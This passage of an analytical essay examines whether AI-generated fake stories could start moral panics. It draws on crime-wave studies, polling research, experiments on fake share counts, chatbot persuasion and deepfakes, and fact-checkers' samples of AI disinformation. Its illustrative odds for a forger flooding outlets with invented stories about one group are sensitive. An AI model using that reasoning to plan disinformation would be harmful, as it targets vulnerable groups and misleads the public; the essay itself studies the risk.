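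He also notes that the main American newspapers, newsmagazines and network news programmes paid almost no attention to claims of satanic abuse. Religious publishers and broadcasters carried them, as did sensational talk shows. The panic therefore did not need much front-page coverage, but it did need other outlets with large audiences. Most claims that circulate outside the main news never spread that widely. *Debating Empirical Questions on the Internet* followed rival online claims about the size of the crowds at two American rallies, one led by the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the other by the comedians Jon Stewart and Stephen Colbert. Those claims attracted little public attention.

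### Crime waves without more crime

A story that gets coverage need not reflect any change in the world. Late in 1976, newspapers and television stations in New York reported a wave of crime against old people. In *Crime Waves as Ideology* (1978), the sociologist Mark Fishman compared the coverage with police figures. Murders of old people had fallen since the previous year. Some other crimes against them had risen, but so had the same crimes against everyone else.

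Fishman called a crime wave "a kind of social awareness of crime", something people discuss at the grocery store and a mayor denounces at a press conference. Journalists produce it with what he called a crime wave theme, a label that makes separate incidents look like the first signs of a trend. Once editors have a theme, they present a robbery that would otherwise have received a short paragraph as the latest example of it.

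Fishman had no survey that measured people's views before and after the coverage. Baker, Nienstedt and colleagues (1983) got one by accident in Phoenix, Arizona, as they describe in *The Impact of a Crime Wave*. They had telephoned 572 randomly chosen residents in September 1979 and another 635 in July 1980 to study a police experiment. Opinions changed so much in between that the data were useless for the experiment.

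| Phoenix households | September 1979 | July 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Said crime in the city had risen in the past year | 61.5% | 76.7% |
| Said crime in their neighbourhood had risen | 26.2% | 35.6% |
| Had a burglary in the past year | 13.0% | 11.4% |
| Had a robbery in the past year | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Had a physical assault in the past year | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Residents suffered about as much crime as before but believed there was more. Police figures for several crimes did rise between the two surveys. Baker and colleagues attribute the rise to a new way of recording offences that the department introduced after its chief retired.

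The city's two newspapers gave crime more prominent and more negative coverage in 1980 than in 1979, though they did not print many more stories about it. In the last six months of 1979 they ran two front-page articles on rising crime figures, and both pointed out that other large cities were doing worse. In the next six months they ran eleven, all negative. Headlines began to carry a running count, such as "35th armed robbery this month", and editorials about crime rose from 20 to 35. Both newspapers were supporting a vote to spend $40 million on new jails, and insiders said the coverage was part of that campaign. The reporters on the police beat and the chiefs of three local forces were also new to one another.

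This coverage changed what people believed more than how frightened they were. In the team's statistical model, the crime wave had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations on the belief that crime was increasing. An increase of one standard deviation in that belief raised fear by 0.34, so the wave raised fear by only about 0.08 in this way. The difference in fear between men and women was more than five times as large. Views changed most among well-educated white residents, who are usually among the least fearful.

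Baker and colleagues studied one city and had no comparison city, so they could say only that the newspapers were the most plausible explanation. Still, Phoenix suggests that newspapers may be able to change minds without a flood of stories. They ran a modest number, many of them about official figures, with a consistent message. They didn't produce a moral panic, because the residents had no particular group to hate.

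The table also shows that people were far more likely to report rising crime in the city than in their own neighbourhood. They can judge their own street from experience but rely mostly on the news for the rest of the city. Invented stories would probably also have more influence when they concern places that readers rarely visit.

### Crime rates, news coverage or politicians

The Phoenix case covered one city over ten months. Katherine Beckett, an American sociologist, studied national opinion over much longer periods to see whether concern about street crime and drugs followed the amount of crime and drug use, the news coverage, or what the government did. She measured concern with polls from Gallup and from the *New York Times* and CBS News. She measured crime with FBI reports from 1964 to 1974, drug use with a national household survey, and news coverage with indexes of television news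 and of the *New York Times*.

Beckett (1994), in *Setting the Public Agenda*, analysed these data with ordinary least squares regression, which estimates how closely two things are related while holding other measured factors constant. Public concern was associated with government initiatives and, to some extent, media initiatives, but not with the reported incidence of crime or drug use. Beckett interpreted this to mean that officials and journalists had shaped concern by how they defined the problem.

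If that is correct, official response helps to cause public concern as well as resulting from it. Judges' sentences seem to have helped cause concern in the mugging scare. A lone forger, who has no ministry or newspaper, would then find it harder to start a panic. But a regression of this kind can't fully settle which came first, because politicians also make speeches about crime when they think voters are worried.

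In *Creating a Crime Wave* (2002), Loo tried to establish the order of events by collecting every available poll that asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" In June 1993, 6 per cent of Americans named crime. At the end of January 1994, 49 per cent did, although the overall crime rate was falling.

Loo attributes the start of this rise to the three main newsmagazines, which together published four cover stories on crime in August 1993, compared with one in all of the 1960s. Two polls in the second week of September put concern at 15 and 16 per cent, but by late September it was back at 6 per cent. Then television and newspapers took up the subject. The three networks had been broadcasting about three stories a month on crime as a social problem. They broadcast 25 in October, and by January the monthly figure was 74.

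Loo considered other explanations. Killings of children and teenagers rose by 11 per cent between 1992 and 1993, but they had been rising for seven years without any such change in the polls. News of the murder of twelve-year-old Polly Klaas and of a mass shooting on a Long Island train came only in December, after concern had begun to climb. Newspapers were not following the polls either. The *Los Angeles Times* increased its coverage in October, just after its own survey had shown concern falling.

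The first step in this sequence is the weakest. It rests on four September polls by three organisations, and more happened in August than Loo acknowledges, including the murder of basketball player Michael Jordan's father. The largest jump, from 31 to 49 per cent, came within about a week in January 1994. NBC devoted its news programmes to violent crime that week and President Clinton gave his State of the Union address, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of news and politics. Loo and Beckett disagree about who usually leads, but both find that concern can rise when crime does not.

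A folk devil can enter such a story without forgery, as one of the August covers shows. *Time* illustrated "America the Violent" with a menacing figure in gang clothing, but none of the incidents in the article involved a gang member. The article opened with shootings at a McDonald's, a cinema and an estate agent's office.

By contrast, *Moral Panics and Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Policy* (Jennings, Farrall and colleagues, 2017) found that concern about crime in Britain grew along with recorded offences, which rose from 2.5 million in 1979 to 4.5 million in 1990. Until the late 1970s, hardly anyone had named crime as the country's main problem. The paper examined crime, polls, newspapers and government programmes between 1960 and 2010. It also cites research by Peter Enns and Lisa Miller that found a similar link between crime and public attitudes in the United States.

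They used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help to predict another, to see whether changes in government attention to crime came before changes in public and media attention. The changes in government attention did not come first, and attention seemed to pass from the public to the government. In their regression, crime took up more of the Queen's Speech, the government's yearly statement of its plans, when violent crime was rising. Public concern also had more effect in those years, and news coverage had more effect when the public was already concerned.

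The murder of James Bulger in February 1993 had its own effect on public concern about crime. Concern had been falling for several years, but the share of people who named crime as the main problem doubled within a month. Strong support for the death penalty had dropped to 25 per cent in 1991, rose to 45 per cent in 1993 and did not fall back until 2001. Each mention of the case in Parliament was associated with an increase of about 0.28 percentage points in the share of the following year's Queen's Speech that was about crime. This association is weaker evidence than it looks, because politicians mention a case more often when they already intend to act, and the analysis has only 44 years of data for eight explanatory factors.

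These findings can be reconciled. Annual figures can show that concern grew with crime over decades, but they would miss the effect of a speech or television series that worried people for a month. Loo's polls, some taken only days apart, can detect such a brief rise but show little about long-run trends. Most plausibly, actual crime strongly influences the long-run level of worry, while news, politicians and exceptional murders determine when it jumps. There are exceptions. In Britain the share of people who called crime a leading national problem kept rising into the 2000s, after crime had begun to fall, while fear of walking alone after dark declined from 1993.

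A forger might therefore be able to cause a jump in public concern, but would find it very hard to create the long-run worry that makes a jump last. The 1993 newsmagazine covers may have raised concern by about ten points, but the increase was gone by the end of September.

### Some panic, or a chosen one

None of these studies gives the chance that a particular story becomes a panic, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose that each invented story has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and that the stories succeed or fail independently. The chance that a story fails is then 0.999, and the chance that all of *n* stories fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one panic is

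1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each story independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing alarm, the chance that at least one of 100 stories does so is 9.5 per cent. With 5,000 stories it is 99.3 per cent, and on average about five would succeed. Someone who published that many could be nearly sure of causing some alarm, but any particular story chosen in advance would still almost certainly fail.

People who want to start a panic usually care more about its target than about which story starts it. Suppose that the 5,000 stories accuse fifty different groups, with 100 stories about each. Some group will almost certainly become a folk devil, but any particular group has only a 9.5 per cent chance. If the operator instead aimed all 5,000 stories at one group, the formula would again give a 99.3 per cent chance of success. This is the strongest argument that cheap content makes a planned panic possible,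 and it depends entirely on each story's chance of success being independent of the others'.

Stories about the same group would not be independent, because they all depend on the same prior anxiety and the same organisations can answer them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the public is ready to be alarmed about the group. If it is ready, each story has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a panic, and if it is not, no story can start one. The average chance per story is 1 in 1,000, but no number of stories can raise the chance of a panic above 10 per cent.

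Limited room on the agenda has a different effect. Suppose the national news has space for ten stories, however many compete, and each story that gets in has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a panic. If 100 stories compete, each has a 1 in 10 chance of getting in, so its overall chance of starting a panic is again 1 in 1,000. If 5,000 compete, the news still takes only ten, so the additional 4,900 stories reduce each story's chance without making a panic more likely.

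| Illustrative assumption | Some panic, 100 stories | Some panic, 5,000 stories | One chosen story among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent stories, unlimited room | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| Independent stories, room for ten | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.002% |
| All depend on one public mood, unlimited room | 6.3% | 10.0% | 0.1% |

Editors may ignore one odd report, but several similar reports can look like a trend, as they did in Phoenix and New York. Suppose that an editor believes 1 invented report in 100 and needs five before announcing a trend. A hundred invented reports would then produce a trend story only 0.3 per cent of the time, but 5,000 would almost always produce one. This calculation makes the assumption most favourable to a forger with AI, that editors go on believing reports at the same rate, though one exposed fake would probably make them check the others. Even a trend story is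 still some way from a panic.

Real counts allow a rough check on the figure of 1 in 1,000. Best names 31 crime problems that have alarmed Americans in the past forty years and says that his list is incomplete. By Loo's figures, 2,697 minors died by homicide in the United States in 1993. Assuming a round 2,000 a year, there would have been 80,000 such deaths over forty years. Even if every scare on Best's list had begun with one of them, only about 1 in 2,600 would have set off a scare. The odds were better for the few that received national coverage. But most of Best's scares had nothing to do with a child's murder, and many never became full moral panics.

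## Experiments on outrage, fake popularity and AI-made stories

Polls can show that public concern has jumped, but they seldom show why. Experiments can help identify the cause because researchers can change one feature of a message, such as the number of shares displayed under it, and keep everything else the same. But most experiments last only minutes and involve people who never meet, so a panic can't develop. Researchers have instead tested some of the separate steps that a panic built on AI-generated content would need.

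### Outraged replies on Twitter

Puryear, Vandello and Gray (2024), in *Moral Panics on Social Media Are Fueled by Signals of Virality*, describe how a panic might build online. A user comes across a possible threat and sees from the share and like counts, which they call signals of virality, that many other people are paying attention to it. The user then feels that society is in danger and expresses outrage to punish whoever is responsible. Earlier research had found that outraged posts spread further. Puryear and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing that a post has spread also makes people angrier.

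Puryear and colleagues first analysed 237,230 tweets and replies about climate change, immigration and COVID-19. They used a program that other researchers had trained on 26,000 tweets to judge whether each reply expressed outrage. They then estimated how the odds of an outraged reply changed with the number of retweets, measured on a logarithmic scale, where each unit multiplies the number of retweets by the same amount. For each unit, the odds of outrage rose by 5 per cent for climate change, 7 per cent for COVID-19 and 1 per cent for immigration.

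These effects are small but add up over a large range. If the logarithm is natural, each unit means about 2.7 times as many retweets, and going from 10 retweets to 10,000 covers 6.9 units. Over that range, the odds of outrage would rise by about 40 per cent for climate change, 60 per cent for COVID-19 and 7 per cent for immigration. If one in ten replies to an obscure tweet about climate change were outraged (an invented figure), the share for a tweet with a thousand times as many retweets would be between 13 and 14 per cent.

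The analysis allowed for other explanations, including outrage in the original tweet, its style, its author's follower count, and the political views of both sides. Popularity was also associated with outrage among tweets on the same narrow topic, such as a COVID-19 outbreak on an American warship. The relationship was stronger for issues that users probably already worried about. For climate change, the odds ratio was 1.06 among liberals and 1.03 among conservatives. For immigration, it was 1.03 among conservatives, with no reliable relationship among liberals.

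Results like these need some caution. *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) used similar data to check an earlier finding that tweets with moral and emotional words get more retweets. Before adjustment for other factors, the finding held in only two of six collections of tweets, and adjustment removed it from one of those two. For comparison, the researchers also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters got more retweets in four of the six collections, and the letters predicted retweets better than the moral words did in five, even though they are not a plausible reason to share a tweet. Large collections of tweets contain many small correlations of this kind, and a researcher's choice of adjustments can create or remove them.

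Burton and colleagues tested a different claim, so they did not refute Puryear's, but odds ratios between 1.01 and 1.07 are small enough to raise the same doubt. People may also share the most provocative tweets most widely, and no measure of style can fully capture how provocative a tweet is.

### Five experiments with invented share counts

Puryear and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the share counts themselves. They ran five experiments with 1,499 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw posts that appeared to have either thousands of retweets or almost none. They then rated on 7-point scales how much danger they felt and how likely they were to respond with outrage. The table shows how much higher the average ratings were when a post looked popular.

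| Posts | People | Rise in perceived danger | Rise in outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From political opponents | 319 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Prejudiced | 102 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Prejudiced or merely annoying | 189 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| An invented trend for making dogs dizzy | 396 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| A teenager recommending petrol fumes | 493 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In the experiments on political opponents and prejudice, participants rated how dangerous the post itself was. In the others, they rated statements about society, such as that the post made them feel "chaos and anarchy could erupt around us".

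The experiment on political opponents also included posts from participants' own side, which warned about issues such as police violence or the Mexican border. When a warning looked popular, people thought the issue was more dangerous, but they were not reliably more inclined to express outrage. Puryear and colleagues suggest that a popular warning may also reassure people that someone is already dealing with the problem. If so, fake popularity would increase outrage less for a claims-maker's warning than for a post by the supposed offender.

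A small amount of fake popularity may not be enough to increase outrage. Outrage rose by 0.23 for the prejudiced posts that had between 200 and 400 retweets, but that rise could be due to chance.

Popularity made prejudiced posts and annoying ones, such as a post by a teenager who had nagged a father into buying a car, seem more dangerous by about the same amount. Puryear and colleagues had expected it to have a larger effect on the prejudiced posts. When they separated participants by politics, popularity raised the perceived danger of prejudice among liberals, by 0.60, and of annoying behaviour among conservatives, by 0.35. This comparison is weak evidence because it was unplanned and the study had only 189 participants, but it fits Cohen's view that successful panics resonate with anxieties people already have.

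### The trend that didn't exist

The experiment most relevant to synthetic content used a made-up practice. Participants saw a headline about dog owners who posted videos of themselves making their dogs dizzy, then a tweet from someone doing it with a laser pointer, under the hashtag #dizzydogging. For half of them the tweet had one retweet and one like, and for the rest it had 4,367 retweets and about 16,200 likes. Those who saw the popular version gave higher average ratings of danger (2.67 versus 2.17) and of their intention to express outrage (2.87 versus 2.27). Liberals and conservatives reacted alike.

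Fake popularity can therefore raise alarm about an invented threat. But even participants who saw the popular version averaged well below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. The trend was new, but Americans already disapproved of hurting dogs for fun. Giving people a new example of something they already condemn is easier than making them condemn something they had never minded.

The last experiment used a story about a teenager who urged schoolmates to inhale petrol fumes. Popularity raised perceived danger by 0.73. It also made participants more likely to say they would post about it, and that a reply condemning the whole situation, or one expressing sadness, was close to what they would write. They were no more likely to choose a reply that attacked the teenager, perhaps because they felt sorry for someone so young. Popularity therefore increased concern but not hostility toward a person,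 and such a sympathetic culprit would make a poor folk devil.

This experiment also suggests why share counts matter. People who thought the post was influencing others were more likely to favour outraged replies, and this belief predicted outrage better than the belief that others liked the post. That reaction makes sense if the count is real, because a dangerous idea that reaches thousands of teenagers is a bigger problem than one that reaches three. A fake count, like the AI swarms that Schroeder's group warns about, exploits this usually sensible reaction.

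All five experiments measured people's stated intentions once, immediately after they read the post. Paid participants were probably also more attentive than people casually scrolling through social media. The participants' responses are closer to the start of an online firestorm than to a moral panic in Cohen's sense. Puryear and colleagues use the term much more loosely when they write that moral panics seem to appear almost daily on social media.

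These studies also suggest that popularity and outrage may reinforce each other, since outraged posts spread further and widely spread posts provoke more outrage. Whether this cycle grows or dies out depends on how strong each effect is. By the climate-change estimate, a tweet with 10 per cent more retweets has only about half a per cent higher odds of an outraged reply. For this effect alone to sustain the cycle, that extra half per cent of outrage would have to bring in another 10 per cent of retweets, which seems unlikely. If a post does take off, outrage probably grows mostly because more people see the post, with each of them only slightly angrier as a result of its popularity.

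### Sharing, signing and paying attention

Even a lot of online outrage may lead to little else. Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, collected 1,286,442 posts on X, formerly Twitter, that linked to 24,785 petitions on one large website. They detected outrage with the same program as Puryear and colleagues and compared it with the number of likes, reposts and signatures.

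| Language of the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Action and goals | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| Shared identity ("we", "us") | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Kindness and generosity | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

A figure of 1.00 means no relationship. Petitions whose supporters posted with more outrage got more likes and reposts but no more signatures. More constructive language was linked to more signatures but had little or no link to sharing. Outrage may still have helped indirectly, because petitions with more reposts got more signatures. But among petitions with the same number of reposts, those whose supporters expressed more outrage had slightly fewer signatures.

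Leach and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are only correlations, and Burton's warning about small effects in large collections of tweets applies to them too. Many people may also have found the petitions by email or on other sites, which would weaken any link between posts on X and signatures. But the result is a good reason not to use likes and reposts as a measure of public feeling. A journalist or minister who judges the public mood by what is spreading on X will tend to see the causes that anger people, whether or not those people would even sign a petition.

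In experiments, AI chatbots have persuaded people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues paid 14,779 British adults to talk to a chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, which meant entering a name and email address on another website. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study, and 19.7 points more likely in another, than people who had talked to a chatbot about something neutral.

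The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Each study compared only 8 or 15 versions of the chatbot, too few to rule out a moderate connection between changing opinions and getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If fear works like support for a petition, AI would be better at getting anxious people to act than at frightening people who weren't already worried, so someone trying to start a panic would still depend on existing anxiety.

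Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it may be hard to get people to talk to a chatbot for seven minutes without paying them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this matters. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

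After five weeks only a third of these participants had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 per cent had come across it. The group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's opinions vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical vote, the first group moved by 1 percentage point and the second by 21.

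Lack of exposure explains only part of this. If the 40 per cent who never came across the subject did not change at all, the average effect on the other 60 per cent was still only about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A chatbot's remark during a discussion of household budgets differs from a frightening video in a news feed, so the figures may not apply to panics, but they show how much an effect can shrink when people are busy with something else. If fake share counts lost the same proportion of their effect in everyday use, the #dizzydogging tweet would have raised perceived danger by about 0.05 points instead of 0.50.

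### AI-written stories and AI-made video

Using AI to spread false stories saves time and money, but the stories are not much more convincing than ones people write. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (2026), Stefkovics and Gere showed 27,000 people in 27 European countries eight short headlines about the war between Russia and Ukraine. Four headlines were true and four were false, and AI had produced two of each. People had written the rest. Participants did not know which were which.

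Participants rated 57 per cent of the true headlines and 34 per cent of the false ones as mostly or completely real. On a 4-point scale, the false headlines made by AI scored only about 0.05 higher than those made by people, and participants were nearly as willing to share one kind as the other. The pattern was similar in all 27 countries, and people in countries that border Russia or Ukraine did no better or worse than others.

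About a third of the false headlines were believable whoever made them, which may be the more useful finding for anyone trying to start a panic. AI can produce far more headlines for the same money, but the extra headlines help only if they make a panic more likely.

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that video frightens people more than text, though the idea seems natural, especially after the Birmingham attack. *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) compared deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings of things that did not happen, with cheapfakes, which people make with simple editing. People found neither more believable than the same false message in writing, and found a deepfake with an anti-immigration message less believable than a similar cheapfake. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026), an American experiment with 982 people,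 found that genuine video with a false description was more believable than text when the subject was the war in Ukraine, but not when it was the disappearance of the airliner MH370. AI-made still images were no more believable than text on either subject.

AI video has improved quickly, so older experiments may underestimate its effects. But *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (July 2026) also reports that an AI-made video affected people's emotions and policy views no more than a long written account did, although the researchers had expected the video to have a stronger effect. However, a review, *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, describes two experiments in which people found false messages more vivid and credible as deepfakes than as text or text with a photograph.

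One possible explanation is that these experiments made everyone read the text. On a phone, people can ignore a paragraph more easily than a video of a dog attacking a child. Video may therefore be better at getting attention, which an experiment can't detect if it makes everyone pay attention.

### Warnings and labels

If a fabricated video began to cause alarm, the police or the platform would probably say that it was fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, that tested how well this works. In two of them, participants watched what looked like a secretly filmed conversation in a bar, in which a fictional local official admitted to taking a bribe. Some had first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. In a control version, the noise of a slot machine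 drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated the official's guilt on a scale from −3 to +3.

In the larger experiment, the average rating was −0.29 for people who could not hear the confession, 2.14 for those who saw the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 for those who saw it with one. The warning removed nearly two thirds of the video's effect. Even people who said they believed the warning tended to rely on what they had seen. The remaining experiment, in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat, had similar results.

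Other participants saw a real recording of an actor playing the official, and a false warning that it was a deepfake also lowered their average rating of guilt, from 2.18 to 1.29. Someone incriminated by a genuine video could exploit this by calling it fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the official and the deepfake of him were both fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as the only clue in a story. In the larger experiment, no more than about fifty people watched each version. The warning also came before the video, whereas police usually deny a rumour after people have come across it. Still, a fake may plausibly leave some suspicion after an official denial, especially if people were already suspicious of the accused.

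Labels that say only that AI made something have a weaker effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label on a news article about universal basic income made participants think it less accurate but changed little else. Stefkovics and Gere mention earlier experiments in which such labels made people doubt true headlines. As more newspapers use AI to help write accurate articles, these labels will be a poor guide to which stories are false.

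### Hostility toward a group

Most experiments on deepfakes examine what viewers think of one person. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The Dutch participants saw a deepfake of a moderate politician, Sybrand Buma, giving an extreme speech against immigrants. It damaged his reputation, even among viewers who realised it was fake. *Beyond Credibility* reports a similar result from an experiment with 802 people. Few viewers found the deepfake credible, but it still gave viewers a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician.

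To create a folk devil, a forger would need the Buma video to make viewers think worse of immigrants, but viewers disgusted by the speaker might do the opposite. If the forger instead accused one invented immigrant, viewers would have to generalise from that person to the whole group. The history of mugging suggests they may do this readily if they already hold the stereotype.

A more suitable experiment would show people frightening stories about a group and then ask them about the group. Manzoni et al. used this design to study how emotions affect views on policy, randomly assigning 12,000 adults in Italy to read sensational news stories about crimes by immigrants. Using the same design with AI-written stories, some with large fake share counts and some without, would come much closer to testing how a panic starts than asking people whether a headline is believable.

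The evidence that AI can reduce hostility is better. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports five studies. The researchers had a chatbot play a typical supporter of the opposing political party, and people who talked to it became less hostile to the other side. The researchers reasoned that most people have an exaggerated idea of their opponents, so even an accurate portrayal should improve it. A chatbot that played a caricature might increase hostility, but the effect would be smaller if people already believed the caricature.

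### How long the effects last

Even a brief moral panic has to last long enough for journalists and officials to respond, which took at least several days in the dog cases. Some effects of talking to AI last that long. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot gave people a favourable view of social media. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and about 60 per cent of that change remained three weeks later.

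Most of the effect disappears over longer periods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people five to ten months after they had discussed a political or social question with an AI or a human persuader. Those who had talked to the AI kept about 14 per cent of the change in their views. In a separate test, the researchers compared AI with professional charity fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on whether people gave again.

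A campaign that renewed its message every few weeks might keep opinions from drifting back, as each bank holiday renewed the alarm over Mods and Rockers. But the experiments that lasted longest involved conversations of several minutes, on subjects that frightened hardly anyone. Fear may fade more quickly than an opinion about social media, or more slowly if people notice new examples of the threat. Puryear and colleagues asked about each post only once, so it is unclear whether people were still worried the next day.

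## AI-made content in circulation

To find out which AI-made falsehoods people come across in ordinary life, researchers have to collect them from social media, because participants in experiments see only what the experimenters choose. The platforms give researchers little data, so the collections are lopsided, and many concern Britain. They still show which subjects the makers choose and how far their work spreads. Journalists have also tracked down some of the makers.

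### 112 cases from a fact-checking charity

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 fact checks of content that AI had made or altered, or might have. The British charity Full Fact published them between January 2025 and March 2026. Such checks made up 24 per cent of its output in that period, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. The 66 videos and 46 images they covered drew tens of millions of views in total.

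Politics came up in 71 of the 112 items. Many imitated Keir Starmer, then the prime minister, announcing made-up, unpopular measures such as a tax on Christmas decorations or a ban on carrying hot drinks in public. Only 18 items concerned communities and migration, the subject most likely to produce a folk devil. Apart from some of the conspiracy theories, the subjects closely followed the mainstream news.

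To judge whether an item could do harm, the team used a model that Peter Cunliffe-Jones had developed from 250 earlier examples of false information. Raters ask four questions in order and stop at the first "no".

| Question | Items that failed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Would believers have a substantially false picture of events? | 17 | 95 |
| Could acting on that belief cause real harm? | 19 | 76 |
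| Did enough people believe it? | 24 | 52 |
| Were believers able to act on it, and did they have a motive? | 6 | 46 |

An AI-made picture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, in American custody failed the first question because American forces had in fact captured him. Fake pictures of the former prime minister Rishi Sunak in a hospital bed failed the second because they were unlikely to do serious harm. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had 1.8 million views but failed the third because most commenters could see it was fake. Many people believed a video of Hurricane Melissa, but it failed the last question because most of them lived nowhere near the storm.

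Raters judged that the 46 items that passed could contribute to some specific harm. They also needed earlier research showing that similar claims had led to similar harm in similar circumstances. This is a reasonable standard for deciding which claims to check, but it doesn't establish that any of the 46 did harm, as Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The model is also an imperfect guide to moral panics. It doesn't treat passing fear or anger as harm, although a panic might begin that way, and it includes harms unrelated to panics, such as losing money to a scam.

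The sample has other limits. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading widely or look important, so the proportion with potential for harm is probably higher in this sample than among AI-made falsehoods in general. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases and almost certain in another 13. Some of the supposed AI voices may have been human impersonators. Raters judged belief partly from the comments, and people who comment may be more sceptical, or more credulous, than people who don't. The team did not rate a matching set of falsehoods made without AI, so the figures can't show whether using AI made the content more harmful.

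Twenty-two items had at least a million views, and more than half of these had little or no potential for harm, compared with 59 per cent of the whole sample. Popularity therefore seems to have been a poor predictor of potential for harm. The most popular item, a picture of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey, had more than 11 million views on X.

### The axe-wielding mob and the defecting MP

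An AI-made image that circulated in February 2025 showed a "migrant mob" of masked men carrying axes in a Birmingham hospital. No such incident had happened. Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the image, which received more than 1.7 million views. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged the image one of only two items in their sample that could help trigger unrest or be used to justify it. The other was a set of fake pictures of British vigilantes slashing migrants' boats.

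The Birmingham image met several of the conditions for a panic. Many people in Britain were already worried about migrants, who made a suitable folk devil, and the image showed a shocking event in a named city. Musk gave it an enormous audience, but he is an unusual claims-maker because many British journalists and officials would not treat him as an authority on events in Birmingham. The claim was also easy to check, because hospital staff would know whether men with axes had been there.

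In the other case, Full Fact checked an AI-made video in October 2025 in which George Freeman, a Conservative MP, appeared to announce that he was joining Reform UK, a rival party to the right of the Conservatives. The video had a much smaller audience, with only about 2,000 views, but journalists reported on it and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions on 3 December. Full Fact had exposed it more than six weeks earlier, so MPs were presumably discussing a known fake. The case had no folk devil, except perhaps the technology itself.

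Parliament took an interest because the victim was an MP. The same video about a shopkeeper would probably have gone unnoticed. A forger could therefore conceivably get official attention without many views by reaching one person with power. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give a disastrous example that did not involve AI. Few South Africans had heard of a biologist's false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy because of it.

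### How often AI-made posts go viral

Full Fact's sample can't show whether AI-made content spreads further than other misleading content. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tried to measure this on X. They used Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to posts they consider misleading and other users rate the corrections. The data set has about 66,000 images and 86,000 videos, each with a note. A program sorted them into genuine material with a false description, edited material, and AI-generated material.

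For each post they added up reposts, likes and replies. A post was viral if its total was in the top 1 per cent that month for images or for videos. They then calculated a "virality share" for each category *c* in each month *m*:

V(c, m) = P(c | viral, m) ÷ P(c | m)

The virality share is a category's share of the month's viral posts divided by its share of all the month's posts in the data set. A result of 1 means that the category's posts go viral at the same rate as posts overall. Suppose a month has 2,000 misleading images, and 320 of them, or 16 per cent, are AI-generated. The viral posts are the top 1 per cent, or 20 images. If five of those, or 25 per cent, are AI-generated, the virality share is 25 divided by 16, or 1.56.

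| Category | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Genuine, with a false description | 0.91 | 0.97 |

These figures are averages over all the months. Much as in the invented example, roughly five AI-made images a month reached the top 20, when three would have been expected. For videos, the excess was about one a month. Because there were so few viral posts, the monthly figures vary a good deal, but AI-made content was ahead in most months.

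Dividing by each category's monthly share adjusts for the growing number of AI-made posts, but the measure does not control for anything else, including an account's follower count, a post's topic or paid promotion. If accounts with large followings, such as Musk's, post AI images especially often, the measure will overstate how readily those images spread.

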